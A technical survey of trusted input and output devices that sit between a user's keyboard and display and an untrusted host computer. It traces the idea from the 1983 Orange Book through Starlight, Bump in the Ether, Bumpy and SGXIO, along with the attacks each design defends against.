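# Trusted hardware between a user and an untrusted computer: protecting the display and keyboard

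## How keystrokes and pixels travel, and who can reach them

A trusted input and output device is a small piece of hardware that sits between a computer and its keyboard and display. It handles sensitive keystrokes and pixels itself, so the computer cannot secretly read or change them. Designers of these devices assume that an attacker controls the computer. They move the few things that matter, such as a password, the amount of a payment or the text of a private letter, onto hardware simple enough to inspect, rather than trying to repair the computer or find the intruder. The idea goes back to government security rules of the 1980s, and engineers have built versions of it since, mostly as research prototypes.

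In such a design, the *host* is a powerful, general-purpose computer that is assumed to be compromised. The *mediator* is a small device that the user's input and output pass through and that the host cannot control. The aim is a *trusted path*, a channel between the user and a trusted program that nothing else can read, alter or imitate. According to the survey *SoK* (2022), engineers now also use the term for a channel between a program and a device, with no person involved. The older meaning applies to keyboards and displays.

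A trusted path has to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only the intended people and programs can read the data. A keylogger, which copies every key press, breaks the confidentiality of a password without changing anything. Input integrity means that the receiver gets what the user meant to enter. Malware that replaces the account number in a bank transfer breaks it. Output integrity means that the user sees what the trusted sender meant to show. *Fidelius* (Eskandarian, Cogan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of malware that swaps the labels "username" and "password" on a form, so that the user types the password into a field that the website may protect far less carefully.

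*PROTECTION* (Dhar, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020) shows why input and output must be protected together. Suppose a user types 100 into a field, but the host draws only 10 on the screen. The user assumes they mistyped and adds another zero, so the host now holds 1000. A device that certified each keystroke would certify the wrong number, because the user did press every key.

### From the key to the application

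The pseudonymous engineer jaseg (2016) proposed an interceptor on a laptop's display and keyboard lines in *Untrusting the CPU*, a hacker congress talk transcribed by C3Subtitles. The talk traces both lines on a Lenovo ThinkPad X230, an ordinary Intel laptop. The keys sit on a matrix of switches with almost no electronics. Pressing A closes one switch, which the embedded controller, a chip on the main board, detects by continuously scanning the matrix.

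That chip is a small computer that runs its own program. Gedeon and Nashif, both of Intel, describe it as the first device in the laptop to receive power and the one that switches on the rest in the right order. Whoever controls its program can record, suppress or invent key presses before any part of the operating system has run. Hackaday's *EC Hacking* quotes a security notice saying that, on some older ThinkPads, anyone with administrator rights or physical access could load unsigned firmware (software stored in a chip that runs the hardware directly) into the controller. Most manufacturers keep this code closed. System76, a maker of Linux laptops, publishes its own but cannot share the data sheets for most of the chips it runs on, so outsiders can read the code but cannot fully check it against the hardware.

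On a desktop computer, the first controller is usually inside the keyboard, and the key press travels over USB. The *Device Class Definition for Human Interface Devices (HID) Version 1.11* (2000) defines a basic eight-byte report. The first byte holds one bit for each modifier key, such as Shift or Ctrl, and the host ignores the second. The remaining six bytes can each hold the code of one pressed key; the code for A is 04 in hexadecimal. The keyboard sends the report only when software on the host requests it, which happens at a fixed interval, as OSDev Wiki's *USB Human Interface Devices* explains.

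Nothing in the eight-byte report proves which device sent it. A device on the cable can copy the report or send one of its own. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) makes this point about hardware keyloggers, and adds that some software-based trusted paths rely on the USB bus and the peripherals behaving according to specification. The host also determines what a key press means. It uses a table to turn 04 into a letter and decides how many letters a long press produces.

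The keystroke then reaches the operating system. The input documentation in Android's copy of the Linux source describes a driver that talks to the hardware and passes the keystroke to a central input module. The Linux kernel documentation says one standard interface then passes events "straight to the program, with timestamps". Code with the privileges of the kernel, the core of the operating system, can read or rewrite the event at any point on this path, and so can a driver unrelated to the keyboard. Schneier (2017) noted a keylogger in audio software in *Keylogger Found in HP Laptop Audio Drivers*.

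The application receives the letter last, and other programs may receive it too. Langweg and Kristiansen's *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* examined Windows 2000 and XP, where all programs on one desktop could capture and change each other's windows. A program could also install a hook to read other programs' keystrokes, or place simulated key presses in the system's input queue, where they looked like real ones. Later versions of Windows restrict some of this, but those restrictions can fail if the operating system enforcing them is compromised.

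### From the application to the panel

When the application shows the A, a text renderer turns the character code into a small pattern of pixels. The operating system combines the windows of all programs into one picture, the graphics processor writes that picture into memory, and a display circuit sends it out line by line, many times a second. The application, the window system, the graphics driver and the kernel can each read or alter the letter on the way. Changing one character's pixel pattern can turn a 1 into a 7, and no later stage can detect the change.

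On the X230, the picture leaves the main electronics over an LVDS (low-voltage differential signalling) link, which carries uncompressed, unencrypted pixel data with timing signals between the lines and frames. A defender can therefore put a device on the link to replace part of the picture without any help from the software that produced it. Newer laptops use embedded DisplayPort, which according to jaseg is much the same with some protocol layers on top.

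A cheap microcontroller can handle the data from a keyboard but is far too slow for the data sent to a screen. A keyboard that delivers eight bytes every 10 milliseconds produces 800 bytes a second. A screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three bytes per pixel and 60 frames a second, needs about 373 million bytes a second.

The last device in the path is the monitor. A desktop monitor has its own processor and firmware, beyond the reach of any mediator between it and the computer, and could show something other than what it receives. Neither Eskandarian and colleagues nor Dhar and colleagues solve this problem, as both assume that the monitor and keyboard are trustworthy.

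### Firmware that the owner cannot inspect

The Intel Management Engine (ME) can reach the paths of both keystrokes and pixels, although neither runs through it. It is a small, separate processor in the platform controller hub, the chip that carries almost all traffic between the main processor and external devices. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, a research paper on a flaw that Intel acknowledged in 2017, states that the ME can intercept and modify network packets and graphics images and has full access to USB devices. Skochinsky (2014) adds that the ME can run while the computer is off but plugged in, and has its own connection to the network interface.

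Intel has discussed the engine publicly. In *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine*, its researchers Hasarfaty and Moyal (2019) call it the platform's root of trust, meaning that the checks on all other parts depend on it working correctly. They also list hardware in the engine that lets a company's administrator take over USB devices, keyboard, screen and mouse remotely. The access that worries security researchers is therefore partly a product feature. AMD's processors contain a counterpart, which AMD locks down in the same way, according to *Why Intel will never let owners control the ME*, an essay on a personal website.

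The computer's owner cannot control this code. Intel signs it and for years stored it in a compressed form that outsiders could not unpack. Once researchers had worked out the compression, they found a serious error. A start-up module read an unsigned configuration file, and an oversized file overwrote memory next to the space reserved for it. An attacker could use this to redirect a pointer and start a process with whatever rights the attack needed. The error affected Intel's sixth-, seventh- and eighth-generation Core processors.

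An attacker needed write access to the engine's part of the flash memory to exploit the flaw. Computer makers should block that access, but many had failed to, and someone with physical access to the hardware could always get it. Hasarfaty and Moyal report that both steps of the attack are now blocked, because the pointer lies in read-only memory and the module can no longer create processes. Intel could therefore repair the engine, but an owner could not have done so and could hardly have known about the flaw.

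ACM Queue describes the general problem as "The code that runs with the most privilege has the least visibility." The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. On an ordinary PC, it includes all the parts described so far. For the claim "only the bank can read this password", the TCB extends from the keyboard's controller through the kernel to the Management Engine.

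### Where encryption stops

Encrypting mail does not prevent these attacks, even if the secret key never leaves a smart card. When a user reads mail with GPG, a common encryption program, the host uses the card to unlock the incoming message, then decrypts the text and draws it on the screen. This puts the plaintext in the host's memory, in the graphics memory and on the display line, so an attacker on the host can read it without the key. Outgoing mail is also exposed, because the host has the whole text before GPG encrypts it. When the user signs a document, a hostile host can display one document and send the card another.

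Langweg and Kristiansen list six questions that arise when a person deals with a server through a computer. Cryptography answers the first two, which concern whether the server and the application are talking to the right partner. It does not show the user which program receives the typing or which program drew the window, and it does not show the program whether the user has seen the output or whether a person typed the input. People cannot encrypt or decrypt in their heads, so the last stretch before the eyes and fingers has to carry plaintext. A designer can choose where that stretch begins. In jaseg's proposal, it begins at the display and keyboard lines, outside the main processor and its firmware.

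Chip makers have tried to put the boundary between trusted and untrusted code inside the processor. An *enclave* is a region of execution and memory that the processor shields from the operating system; a password manager could keep its master key in one. Intel's version, SGX, offered about 90 megabytes of enclave memory in 2018. Researchers have broken its protection through side channels. Even without those attacks, SGX has no general trusted path to devices, so a hostile operating system still runs the keyboard driver and receives a typed password before the enclave does. *SGXIO* (Weiser and Werner, 2017) set out to fill this gap.

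Enclaves come with *attestation*, a statement signed by the hardware about which code it runs or which key it generated. A bank's server can demand this statement and refuse to send the payment form if the code's fingerprint in it differs from the expected value. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) distinguishes attestation from secure boot, where the machine itself checks each piece of code before running it. Both checks establish which code is running, but not that it is free of errors. The faulty module in the Management Engine, for example, was Intel's own code.

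A mediator needs hardware that is fast and easy to inspect. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic circuits the designer configures after manufacture. A simple task, such as comparing incoming pixels with a fixed marker, can be built as a circuit that runs at the full speed of the display line without an operating system. A *data diode* is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. A power station can send meter readings out through it, and no command can come back. An ordinary display cable is not a data diode, because the monitor uses some of its wires to send identification data back to the computer.

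Such parts shrink the TCB but cannot eliminate it. *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (2022) considers a machine that runs only one security-critical program. The owner must still trust that program and the root of trust, which includes the start-up code, the memory that stores it, the attestation hardware and the vendor who certifies that hardware's attestations.

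### Five attackers

How much a mediator helps depends on who is attacking.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What a mediator on the keyboard and display lines can do |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in an application | One program, with the rights of the user who started it | Keep protected keystrokes and pixels out of its reach |
| Hostile operating system | The kernel, the drivers and therefore every application | The same, since the kernel is on the host's side of the mediator |
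| Hostile processor or firmware | Everything in the host, below the operating system | The same, provided that the host never receives the plaintext |
| Someone with physical access | The case, the cables and the chips, for minutes or for weeks | Make tampering harder, for instance by erasing its keys when somebody opens it |
| Someone watching the room | A camera or a line of sight to the screen | Nothing |

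The defences above protect against attackers up to different rows of the table. Langweg and Kristiansen defend against malware in an ordinary user account and depend on an intact operating system. Eskandarian and colleagues assume the attacker controls the whole operating system, but they trust the processor's enclave and exclude side channels and physical tampering with the inside of their devices. Dhar and colleagues trust neither the host's operating system nor its hardware, and assume only that nobody breaks into the mediator or the peripherals.

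Physical access is hard to defend against. jaseg concedes that a user who gets a laptop back after a border check cannot be sure it is the same laptop, and an intruder could put another interceptor in front of the mediator. A camera behind the user's shoulder can also capture the screen, because it has to be readable to the user.

No mediator guarantees that the host will remain available. The host still supplies the picture, the network connection and most of the computing, and it can stop at any time. Eskandarian and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker at the operating-system level can block their system indefinitely, though without learning any secrets from it. The user can at least notice a blank screen or a payment that never arrives, but other failures are harder to notice. The host and the network can still observe who writes to whom and when, and a server can leak a secret after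 receiving it securely. Input integrity also does not protect a user whom a fraudster persuades by telephone to send money, because the mediator will deliver the order as typed.

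## 1983 to 1999: from trusted kernels to the first mediator on the cables

In 1983, the US Department of Defense wrote the trusted path into its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which set out what a computer had to do before the department would trust it with classified data. Most people called the document the Orange Book, after the color of its cover. Schafer's personal account of the work, *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, dates the first draft to May 1982 and the orange-covered version to 15 August 1983.

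The Orange Book required the trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer in class B3, the second highest, to offer a trusted path for actions such as logging in or changing security level. The path had to be separate from all others, and users had to be able to distinguish it from them unmistakably. Langweg and Kristiansen quote a further condition from the glossary, that the mechanism "cannot be imitated by untrusted software".

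The requirement guards against fake login screens. Someone on a shared machine leaves a program running that draws a perfect copy of the login screen. The next person types a name and password. The program stores both, prints an error message and quits, and the real login screen appears. The victim assumes they mistyped and tries again.

A *secure attention sequence* defeats this trick. It is a key press or gesture that always reaches the trusted component and that other software cannot intercept. The best-known example is Ctrl+Alt+Del in Windows. The kernel recognises the combination itself and switches to a logon screen on which ordinary programs cannot draw. A user who presses the keys before logging in gets the genuine screen, whatever was on the display. This protects only users who remember to press the keys, because a fake login screen will not prompt them to.

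The kernel itself provides both protections. The host decides what every key press means, including Ctrl+Alt+Del, so an attacker who has changed the kernel can make that combination bring up any screen. The glossary's condition doesn't rule this out, because it covers only untrusted software and the kernel is part of the TCB. The Orange Book's remedy was a better kernel. Designers of a B3 system had to keep everything that protection did not need out of the TCB, and class A1 added mathematical checks of the design. These measures make a hostile or faulty kernel less likely, but they don't protect a user who already has one.

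### A computer in the middle of the path

The classic trusted path ran from a terminal with little computing power to a mainframe. By 1992 that arrangement was disappearing. *Trusted path subsystem for workstations* (Boebert, Hanson and Markham, 1998) describes offices where a cheap computer stood on every desk and exchanged data with servers over a network. The inventors worked for Secure Computing Corporation and filed their design on 10 July 1992. It became US patents 5,596,718 and 5,822,435.

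The server is a multilevel secure computer, which holds data of several classifications and gives each user only the data their clearance allows. Its trusted part can protect itself from other programs on the same machine, but it can't control the user's workstation. Malicious software there can imitate the server's login window and collect the password. The encryption products of the time did not prevent this because they encrypted data only as it left the workstation for the network.

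The inventors therefore moved the encryption to the other side of the workstation, between it and the keyboard and display. Their "trusted path subsystem" is a mediator, and the untrusted workstation is the host. (The patent uses "host computer" for the remote machine, which is called the server below.)

The mediator contains a processor, a unit that encrypts and decrypts, a keyboard manager and a video manager, each manager with its own switch. In normal mode, keystrokes go to the host and the host's picture goes to the display, so the user works as if the mediator were absent. In trusted mode, the keyboard manager captures every keystroke and sends nothing to the host's keyboard port. The encryption unit encrypts the keystrokes with a key it shares with the server.

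The patent describes two versions of the keyboard switch. In one, the keyboard connects directly to the host in normal mode. In the other, which the inventors work out in more detail, the mediator's processor receives keystrokes in both modes and passes them to the host unencrypted in normal mode. A faulty or malicious mediator of the second kind could record everything the user types.

### Inserting a window into the picture

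The video manager has its own video memory, which the host cannot reach. It also contains a multiplexer, an electronic switch that sends either the host's picture or the picture from the mediator's memory to the display.

The host's signal includes timing pulses that mark the start of each line and each frame, and the video manager uses them to count lines and pixels. Suppose the trusted window begins 200 lines down and 300 pixels in, and is 400 pixels wide. The multiplexer passes the first 200 lines unchanged. On the next line it passes 300 pixels from the host, switches to the mediator's memory for 400 pixels, and switches back to the host for the rest of the line. It does the same on each line down to the bottom edge of the window.

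This is an overlay. During those 400 pixels, the host's signal does not reach the display, so no program on the host can draw in the window. The host also cannot read what the window shows, because the two pictures are combined only after the host's has left the machine. With enough memory, the window can fill the whole screen. The inventors regarded this part as ordinary engineering and named a commercial video switch and memory chip that could do it. An interceptor design of 2016 and the prototypes of 2018 to 2020 used the same idea.

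The server can send the finished picture of the window as encrypted data, which the mediator only has to decrypt and store. Alternatively, the mediator's processor can draw the window, which reduces traffic but adds graphics software to the device that everybody has to trust.

### The host as an untrusted carrier

In the main version, the mediator has no network connection. It sends its encrypted packets over a serial cable to a second port on the host, and a communications program on the host forwards them to the server. Encrypted screen data comes back the same way, and the host cannot read the traffic in either direction.

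This arrangement keeps the mediator small by leaving out bulky network software. The inventors point out that the network controllers need no security analysis if only ciphertext passes through them. They also describe a version in which the mediator sits between the host and the network and can encrypt all the user's traffic, but this puts the network interface back in the trusted device.

If each keystroke travels in its own packet, the host can still learn the length of a password by counting packets. The inventors call for integrity protection, so that the receiver detects any change to a packet. They do not describe sequence numbers, which a builder would need to stop the host from resending recorded packets, or say how the mediator and the server come to share a key.

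### One login, step by step

Take a user whose workstation handles secret data and who needs a top-secret file for a few minutes.

1. The user flips a switch on the mediator. The inventors also allow a token, such as a smart card, or a combination of keys. The key combination works as a secure attention sequence, but the mediator responds to it and the host's kernel plays no part.
2. The mediator disconnects the keyboard from the host and turns on a light to show that trusted mode is active.
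3. The trusted part of the server encrypts a login prompt and sends it. The host passes the packets to the mediator, which decrypts them and shows the prompt in the trusted window.
4. The user types the password. The mediator encrypts it and sends it out through the host.
5. The trusted part of the server decrypts the password, checks it and opens the session. The top-secret text then appears in the window, and the host stores none of it in readable form.
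6. The user leaves trusted mode. The light goes out, the window disappears and the keyboard belongs to the host again.

The user can also log in to the mediator itself with a PIN, a fingerprint or a card, and the mediator then passes the result to the server. The inventors note that logging in directly to the server requires less processing power from the mediator.

### Looking at a file before it leaves

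The mediator also lets the user check work done on the untrusted host. In the inventors' example, a user edits a secret document in an ordinary word processor and wants to release the result as unclassified. Malicious software on the host could add secret material to the file after the last edit. To check for this, the user switches to trusted mode, and the host sends the file to the mediator, which displays it in the trusted window. If the text is as expected, the user approves it. The mediator then encrypts and sends that same copy, so the host cannot swap the file between the check and the release.

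A reader can approve only what appears on the screen, and many file formats hold comments, earlier versions or other data that a viewer does not show. Malicious software can also hide information in the visible text, for example in the number of spaces between words. Checking text on the screen works best when the text is short and simple.

Boebert and colleagues extend the idea to email. The mediator looks up the recipients' addresses and public keys in a directory, signs the message, encrypts it and sends it. They allow the directory to be untrusted, but a hostile directory could supply the attacker's key under a recipient's name, and the mediator would then encrypt the message so that the attacker could read it. To prevent this, someone trustworthy would have to certify the keys, and the patent describes no such step.

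### What the user must trust, and must notice

The design removes the workstation, the network and the untrusted part of the server from the TCB, leaving the mediator, the keyboard, the display, the cables between them, and the trusted part of the server. The inventors also suggest running editors, mail programs and a graphical interface on the mediator, although each addition would make it more like the computer it was meant to replace. The only limits would be the mediator's storage and the review needed to approve the software.

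Recognising the genuine window is harder than building it. In normal mode, the host controls every pixel and can draw an exact copy of the trusted window. A user who believes the copy types the password straight into the host. The only sign of the fraud is that the mediator's light stays off, which a user watching the screen can easily overlook.

When the light is on, the user knows that keystrokes are safe from the host, but not which part of the screen is genuine. The host still draws everything around the trusted window and can place a false window beside it, with a false document or false instructions. The inventors also propose showing several trusted windows at once, each with its own security level, which would give the user more to tell apart. They offer no border, colour or reserved screen area to help the user do this. They also report no prototype or user tests, so the patent is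 evidence that someone had worked out the mechanism by 1992, but not that people could use it safely.

### Starlight: a switch and a one-way link

Australia's defence research laboratory set out to let users of a classified network reach a less classified one, such as the Internet, from the same desk. *Starlight* (Anderson, North and colleagues, 1996) presented its device, the Interactive Link, which fits onto ordinary workstations and lets a user keep windows of different security levels on one screen.

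In *Method and means for interconnecting different security level networks*, a patent that goes back to an Australian filing of March 1995, Anderson, Griffin and colleagues (2000) explain how the Link works. It uses two parts to enforce a rule, also found in the Orange Book, that information may flow from a lower classification to a higher one but not the other way.

The first part is a data diode from the low network to the high one. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, a report by Stevens from the same laboratory, describes a diode of this kind. The second part is a keyboard switch, which sends the user's typing to one network or the other. The switch has a lamp, an "accept" button and a controller with four states.

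| State | Lamp | Where the keystrokes go |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Off | Nowhere yet; the switch tests itself |
| Idle | Off | High network |
| Pending | Flashing | High network |
| Active | On | Low network |

To search the Internet, the user moves the pointer into the low window, and software on the high workstation sends a request to the switch. The lamp flashes, but keystrokes still go to the high network until the user presses the button. The lamp then stays lit, and keystrokes go to a computer on the low network, which runs the browser and sends the browser's picture back through the diode to the window on the high workstation. When the pointer leaves the window, the request ends and the switch returns to idle.

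Even if the software that sends the request is hostile, it cannot leak a file. It can send the request at any time, but it cannot press the button, and even when active, the switch forwards only what comes from the input device. The workstation's memory and disk have no connection to the low network.

The one-way link causes problems for the many programs that need replies. A program that uses X Windows, a common graphics system on Unix machines, constantly queries the display software about the state of the screen. The display is on the high side, so no reply may travel down to the program. Anderson and colleagues solve this with an imitation display server on the low side. It receives the same keystrokes and drawing commands as the real one, keeps a matching screen in memory, and replies to the program's queries. A user can copy text from the low window into a high one, but not from a high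 window into the low one.

Anderson and colleagues compare Starlight with the Secure Computing design and stress that Starlight needs no encryption and no special software on a trusted server. The comparison is fair on cost, but the two devices protect different things. Although Starlight keeps classified data off the low network, the workstation still has access to the user's work, draws both windows and can alter what either shows. A Trojan horse on the high side could write "enter your password to continue" into the low window. The inventors argue that the lamp protects confidentiality even against hostile display software, but it does so only if the user heeds it.

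The keyboard can also leak data, because it is switched between the high and low networks and anything left in its memory could cross with it. Anderson and colleagues recommend clearing that memory before each switch to the low side. A decade later, Route Fifty's *Network security's one-way data street* (2005), a laboratory test of the commercial product, still warned that a few classified characters might spill over from the keyboard's buffer, although the testers could not make this happen.

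### Why governments kept using them

Unlike the 1992 design, as far as is known, Starlight became a product. DST Group's *Starlight*, the laboratory's own history, reports that more than 4,500 devices were in daily use by October 2002. It lists the Australian departments of defence and foreign affairs as users and reports installations in the United States, Britain, Canada, Singapore and New Zealand.

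Official certification was part of the appeal. EAL7 is the most thorough level of examination under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. DST Group says the Interactive Link reached that level in 2005, based on mathematical proofs that the laboratory supplied. The claim holds for the diode device, which the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2005) covers, but Route Fifty gives the keyboard switch the lower level EAL5+. The user depends on the switch at least as much as on the diode, so citing EAL7 alone overstates how thoroughly the whole system was evaluated.

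Defence buyers also had a problem that most people did not, because they keep networks of different classification physically apart but their staff need several of them at once. CSIRO's *Cyber security defence and public sectors* (2017) gives the example of ships, which have no room for a separate computer for each network. According to Walsh's *Developing a CC EAL7 Multi-Level Security Capability*, the Australian Defence Force asked for the highest assurance, ordinary commercial computers, and security products that clip onto them. In a 1998 news report, reposted to the Firewall Wizards mailing list, a research leader at the laboratory said that commercial suppliers could not meet such needs.

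The demand continued after the first generation of devices. The same laboratory later built the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, which presents several separate networks as one desktop. According to Computerworld, only one network at a time can receive the user's input, much as with the Starlight switch. Mark Beaumont, who conceived it as a hardware-only device, told the Australian Department of Defence (2021) that it sometimes makes sense to stop an organisation's own networks from communicating.

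These accounts come mostly from the laboratory, its partners and the manufacturer, and they explain better why governments bought such devices than why others did not. Governments were never the only users. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions*, a page from the current seller, lists telecommunications and critical infrastructure companies as customers. But someone who banks from home has no classified network to protect, and a mediator of the 1992 kind is useless to them until the bank installs the matching equipment. Langweg and Kristiansen accept that a separate device could solve the problem for online banking, but reject it because hardware costs money and is slow to distribute to many customers.

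## 2002 to 2017: protected input and output inside the PC

Users must obtain a separate device before it can protect them, but almost everyone who banks online already owns a fast processor. If that processor can run a small program isolated from the operating system and give it control of the keyboard and screen, the user doesn't need a separate device on the cables. The program would also have more information than a device on the display cable, which receives pixels but can't tell which application drew them. A bank's server could use attestation to check which code had handled the typing.

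In 2002, Microsoft announced an early plan to protect input and output inside the PC. It was called Palladium and later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. A small protected kernel, the Nexus, would run beside Windows. Special USB keyboards would encrypt each keystroke, and Windows would pass the ciphertext to the Nexus, which would decrypt it and send it to a trusted program or back to Windows. *Bump in the Ether* (McCune, Perrig and Reiter, 2006) reports that a trusted program could also take over the main display. Microsoft never shipped this protected keyboard and screen, but other designers kept the idea of encrypting keystrokes before they reach the host.

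### Bump in the Ether: typing through a phone

Bump in the Ether routes the keyboard through the user's phone. The phone encrypts each keystroke for one application on the host, so the window system and all other programs receive only ciphertext.

Before it does so, the phone checks the host's software with the help of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the computer's main board. Each time the host loads a program, it computes the program's fingerprint and adds it to a register in the TPM by this rule:

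new value = SHA-1(old value ‖ fingerprint)

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code, and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The final value therefore depends on everything the host has loaded since it started and on the loading order. The TPM signs that value on request.

Entering a password then takes five steps.

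1. The application asks a module in the host's kernel for a protected channel.
2. The phone requests the signed register and a list of the loaded programs. It compares the kernel, the system services and the application with the fingerprints it stored when the user set up the system. If they differ, the phone refuses to pass on any typing.
3. The phone beeps and shows the names of all registered applications, and the user picks one.
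4. The phone and the kernel module derive fresh keys from a secret that they have shared since the user registered the application. The module then gives these keys to the application.
5. The phone encrypts each keystroke and adds a code that reveals any change. The kernel module passes the result to the application, which decrypts it.

The list appears in a different order each time, so users cannot get into the habit of pressing "down, down, Enter" without reading. A counterfeit banking program never appears on the list because nobody registered it. If the user picks a different application from the one that made the request, the phone reports an error.

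All of this depends on the host's kernel, which can read every application's memory, including the decrypted password. The fingerprints show which kernel the computer loaded, but they don't change if an attacker later breaks into the running kernel. Bump in the Ether therefore protects against malware in an application but not against a hostile operating system.

A trustworthy kernel could encrypt the keystrokes itself. McCune and colleagues considered this but kept the phone in the path because they expected people to ignore a warning and keep typing, which a phone that carries the keystrokes can prevent. They also wanted the phone's separate screen, since any program that can fill the main display can imitate a trusted area on it.

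The prototype needed fewer than 1,000 lines of code on the phone, not counting libraries, and about 500 on the host. Checking the host took about two seconds on a Nokia N70. Phones of the time could hold only one Bluetooth connection, so the keyboard sent its keystrokes to the phone over unencrypted infrared, which anyone with a receiver in the room could have read.

### Bumpy: one isolated program per keystroke

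Three years later, the same researchers removed the kernel from the TCB. *Safe Passage for Passwords and Other Sensitive Data* (McCune, Perrig and Reiter, 2009) presents their new system, Bumpy, which uses a processor feature called late launch. The processor suspends the operating system, starts one small program in a clean state and records its fingerprint in the TPM. When the program ends, the operating system resumes.

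When a user types a card number into a shop's web page, Bumpy's interposer, a small computer on the keyboard cable, encrypts every keystroke. The operating system receives the ciphertext and has to start Bumpy's isolated input module to decrypt it. The module normally returns the decrypted keystroke to the operating system as ordinary typing.

The user types @@, a secure attention sequence, to mark what follows as secret. The module then keeps each keystroke and gives the operating system an asterisk instead. When the user presses Tab or Enter, or clicks the mouse, the module passes the stored characters to a second isolated program, which the shop's server supplied and signed. That program encrypts them with the server's key, and the browser sends the encrypted data without being able to read it.

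A phone serves as a status display. It beeps when the module has received @@ and shows the name and icon of the website that will get the secret.

The input module restarts for every keystroke, and the operating system stores its encrypted state between runs. A hostile operating system could return an old copy of that state, from before the user typed @@, and the module would then release the card number as ordinary text. A counter that only moves forward would detect the old copy, but a standard TPM only has to support one increment every five seconds, which is too slow for typing. Bumpy instead has the interposer number the keystrokes. If a number does not match, the module discards the stored secret and requires the interposer to prove that its messages are new. The 1992 patent described no such protection against recorded packets.

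Each keystroke took 141 milliseconds on average, including 66 in the isolated module. McCune and colleagues call the delay mildly noticeable during very fast typing.

They also describe how a hostile operating system could exploit an impatient user. The operating system lets the first secret on a page go through normally, so the phone shows that protection is on. Then it holds back the user's next keystrokes and any further messages to the phone. The user moves to another field, types @@, glances at the phone, which still shows the old message, and types a second secret without waiting for a new beep. The operating system then delivers the keystrokes to the module along with a program from a different, malicious website, and that website receives the secret. A web page could also print "Input your password: @@", so that the user thinks the @@ has already been entered and doesn't type it.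 The researchers planned a user study but had not yet run one.

Bumpy has another weakness: it relies on the browser to tell the module which field the user is filling in, and a hostile browser can give the wrong name. The Bumpy paper treats this as only a disruption of service, but it can also expose a secret. If the "username" and "password" labels are swapped, as in Fidelius's example, a server that keeps usernames in a readable log will log the password too.

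The swap works because Bumpy protects what the user types and lets the host control the screen. The user cannot see the protected text on the main display and the module ignores the backspace key, so Bumpy may be adequate for entering a card number but hardly for writing a letter.

Bumpy also does not fit well among designs without an extra box, because its interposer is a separate device between the keyboard and the computer. The researchers would have preferred a keyboard that encrypts its own input, but could not find a programmable one on sale. They note that wireless keyboards already encrypt their signals to the receiver in the computer, and conclude that the obstacle is the market rather than the technology.

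### Giving the keyboard to a hypervisor

In *Building Verifiable Trusted Path on Commodity x86 Computers*, Zhou, Gligor and colleagues (2012) put a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that controls the processor and memory, underneath the operating system. When a trusted program needs the keyboard, the hypervisor takes it away from the operating system and lets only that program use it, so the keyboard doesn't need to encrypt keystrokes.

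Taking one device away from the operating system is not enough to protect it, because the operating system still controls all the others and can use them to attack it. Weiser and Werner summarise three such attacks, each of which the hypervisor has to block.

Many devices can read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor. A hostile operating system could therefore make the network card copy a password that the trusted program has just put in memory. To prevent this, the hypervisor sets limits on which areas of memory each device can access, and the IOMMU, a unit in modern chipsets, enforces them.

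Device mapping is harder to control. The processor accesses each device through a range of memory addresses, and the trusted program draws on the screen by writing to the graphics card's range. The operating system can reconfigure another device so that its range overlaps the graphics card's, and some of the writes may then go to that device. The hypervisor therefore has to inspect changes to the address settings and refuse any that would overlap a protected device's range.

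Devices send interrupts to signal that they have data. A hostile operating system can make another device send an interrupt that appears to come from the keyboard, and the trusted driver then responds to an event that never happened. The hypervisor must also detect and block these forged interrupts.

USB adds a complication because one controller serves the keyboard and many other devices. Zhou and colleagues later moved the security-relevant parts of the USB software into the trusted area, or had trusted code check their results, and left the rest to the operating system.

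The design strictly separates the trusted programs from the operating system, so the hypervisor also has to start them, give them memory and processor time, and attest them. Each of these jobs adds code that everyone must trust. The user still needs a way to know that the path is genuine, and Zhou and colleagues used a handheld verification device for that. Their design therefore still needs extra hardware, but the user holds it instead of placing it on the cable.

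### SGXIO: a hypervisor and enclaves together

Weiser and Werner wanted to keep the hypervisor small and do without the handheld device. In SGXIO, the banking program runs in an SGX enclave. The ordinary operating system starts the program, schedules it and supplies its memory, but the processor prevents the operating system from reading the enclave's contents. The hypervisor only has to confine the operating system to a virtual machine and reserve the keyboard and display for their trusted drivers.

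The driver presents two virtual devices to the operating system. The first looks like an ordinary keyboard and carries normal typing. When the banking enclave requests a trusted path, the driver encrypts the keystrokes and sends them through the second device. The operating system forwards them to the enclave but cannot read them. A display driver could do the same for a reserved part of the screen, producing an overlay in software.

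The enclave and the driver need a shared key, and SGX makes this cheap. Each enclave has a secret, known to the processor, that no other enclave can fetch. When enclave A wants to talk to enclave B, it picks a random number r and has the processor compute:

key = MAC(secret of B, identity of A ‖ r)

Computing the MAC requires the secret. A keeps the result as the key and sends B A's identity and r. B fetches its own secret and computes the same key. The operating system sees the identity and r but can't compute the key without the secret. It could run its own enclave and ask the processor for a MAC addressed to B, but the processor would insert that enclave's identity, so the key would differ.

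It is harder to verify that the real hypervisor is running, because SGX treats everything outside an enclave as untrusted and gives enclaves no way to check what software runs beneath them. SGXIO records a hash of the hypervisor in a TPM register at start-up, and a special enclave checks the register value signed by the TPM. An attacker who has replaced the hypervisor can forward the enclave's request to another, uncompromised computer, whose TPM then signs the expected value. To prevent this, the manufacturer or system builder has to tell the enclave in advance which TPM belongs to its computer.

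An attacker can also start a second copy of the keyboard driver inside the operating system, without tampering with the hypervisor. The copy has the same code, so it has the same identity and keys. It could send fake keystrokes to the banking program, and a copied display driver could read the program's output. SGXIO hides the TPM and the checking enclave from the operating system, so the copy never receives approval.

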